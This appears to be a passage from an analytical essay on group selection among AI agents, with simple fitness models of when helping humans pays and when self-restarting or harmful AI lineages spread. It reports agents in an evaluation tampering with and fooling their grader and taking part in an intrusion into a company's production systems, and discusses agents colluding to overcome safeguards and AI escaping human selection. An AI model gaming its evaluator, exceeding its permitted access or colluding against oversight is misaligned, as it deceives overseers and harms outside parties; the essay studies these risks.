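Cooperation within a group of AIs may not benefit people outside it. Hendrycks argues that group selection would tend to make AIs cooperate with one another and compete with humans. A mixed group of humans and AIs would lose to a group of only AIs unless the humans contributed something useful. Selection between groups can also intensify conflict between them. Hendrycks gives the example of chimpanzees, which often help members of their own troop and viciously attack other troops.

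In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond and colleagues list selection pressures and emergent agency among seven risk factors. Emergent agency means that a collection of agents has goals or abilities that no member has alone. They warn that developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, even though several agents together might overcome safeguards that work on each one.

Large numbers of agents can harm outsiders together without being an evolutionary individual. Lo and Zhao report that during a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Humans still controlled the agents' reproduction, and nothing in this account suggests that selection between groups had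 shaped them.

Cooperation within a group can harm people outside it, as price-fixing does. Hammond and colleagues cite evidence of collusion between pricing algorithms in the German petrol market. A seller that keeps its price high cooperates with the other sellers, because it leaves them customers it could win by undercutting them. A seller that cuts its price is defecting, and its customers benefit. Suppressing defection would therefore make the sellers more cohesive, but the public would pay more.

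#### What cohesion changes

The fitness formula can include outsiders. Suppose that each cooperative act also does h units of harm to people outside the group. If all members of a group have the same expected success, the act still spreads whenever b is greater than c, because the harm does not affect how many copies the group leaves. If outsiders can make the group lose k copies for each unit of harm, the act spreads only when

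b − c − k × h > 0.

With b = 3, c = 1 and h = 5, the act spreads unless k is above 0.4. Two equally cohesive groups could therefore evolve in opposite directions if one has customers who stop using harmful teams and the other operates where nobody can respond to the harm. Selection between groups favours outsiders' interests only to the extent that those interests affect which groups get copied.

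Cohesion affects what a group can do. In random groups of 20 whose members compete freely, the same act would not spread even if k were zero. Ending competition inside the group removes this obstacle, whether the act is a joint attack or joint work on a vaccine. Hendrycks is therefore right that stronger group selection need not make AIs kinder to people, but it also does not make them hostile unless hostility helps their group spread.

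#### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution describes one way people could influence which AIs spread. The groups in the model are lineages of AI instances that share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can stop every instance in a lineage. If people restart mainly the instances that have helped them, a lineage can gain in the long run by helping, although each helpful act slows its growth. Helping gives a lineage no such advantage if lineages that did nothing benefit equally, as would happen if AI merely made humanity richer and people then supported all lineages alike.

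A simplified example shows how the balance works. Suppose one round in ten brings a failure. In a normal round, an instance that only copies itself leaves two copies, and one that helps people leaves one. After a failure, people restart the helpful instances, each of which leaves one copy, and the others are lost. If a share f of a lineage's instances help, it grows by a factor of 2 − f in a normal round and f in a failure. Its long-run growth rate is

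0.9 × ln(2 − f) + 0.1 × ln f,

which is highest when f is 20%. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure, and then dies out.

If more than about 18% of unhelpful instances also recover, either because people restart them by mistake or because they can restart themselves, the lineage that never helps grows fastest. Lo and Zhao find similar thresholds in their fuller model, where helping disappears if people judge too inaccurately which instances deserve support, or if AI becomes too good at recovering alone. Even where some helping survives, it may be too little to prevent the human population from declining.

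People may also stop checking which AIs have been helpful. Checking takes time and money, and everyone benefits from the better behaviour that results whether or not they help with it, so humans face the second-order free-rider problem too. Stronger penalties do not necessarily solve this, because when evaluation is imperfect, very strong penalties can make evasion more rewarding than compliance.

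In Lo and Zhao's model, AI's dependence on humans gives people some protection. If AI cannot recover from failures alone, a shrinking human population also weakens the AI lineages that are harming it, and under the model's assumptions those lineages cannot drive humans to extinction. Boudry similarly argues that feral AI would be like a parasite, which rarely wipes out its host, and expects well-behaved AIs to help hunt down the others. But the comparison holds only if AI needs people as a parasite needs its host. Boudry notes an exception in the large animals that human hunters drove to extinction, and those hunters had other things to eat. Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, as do Müller and colleagues.
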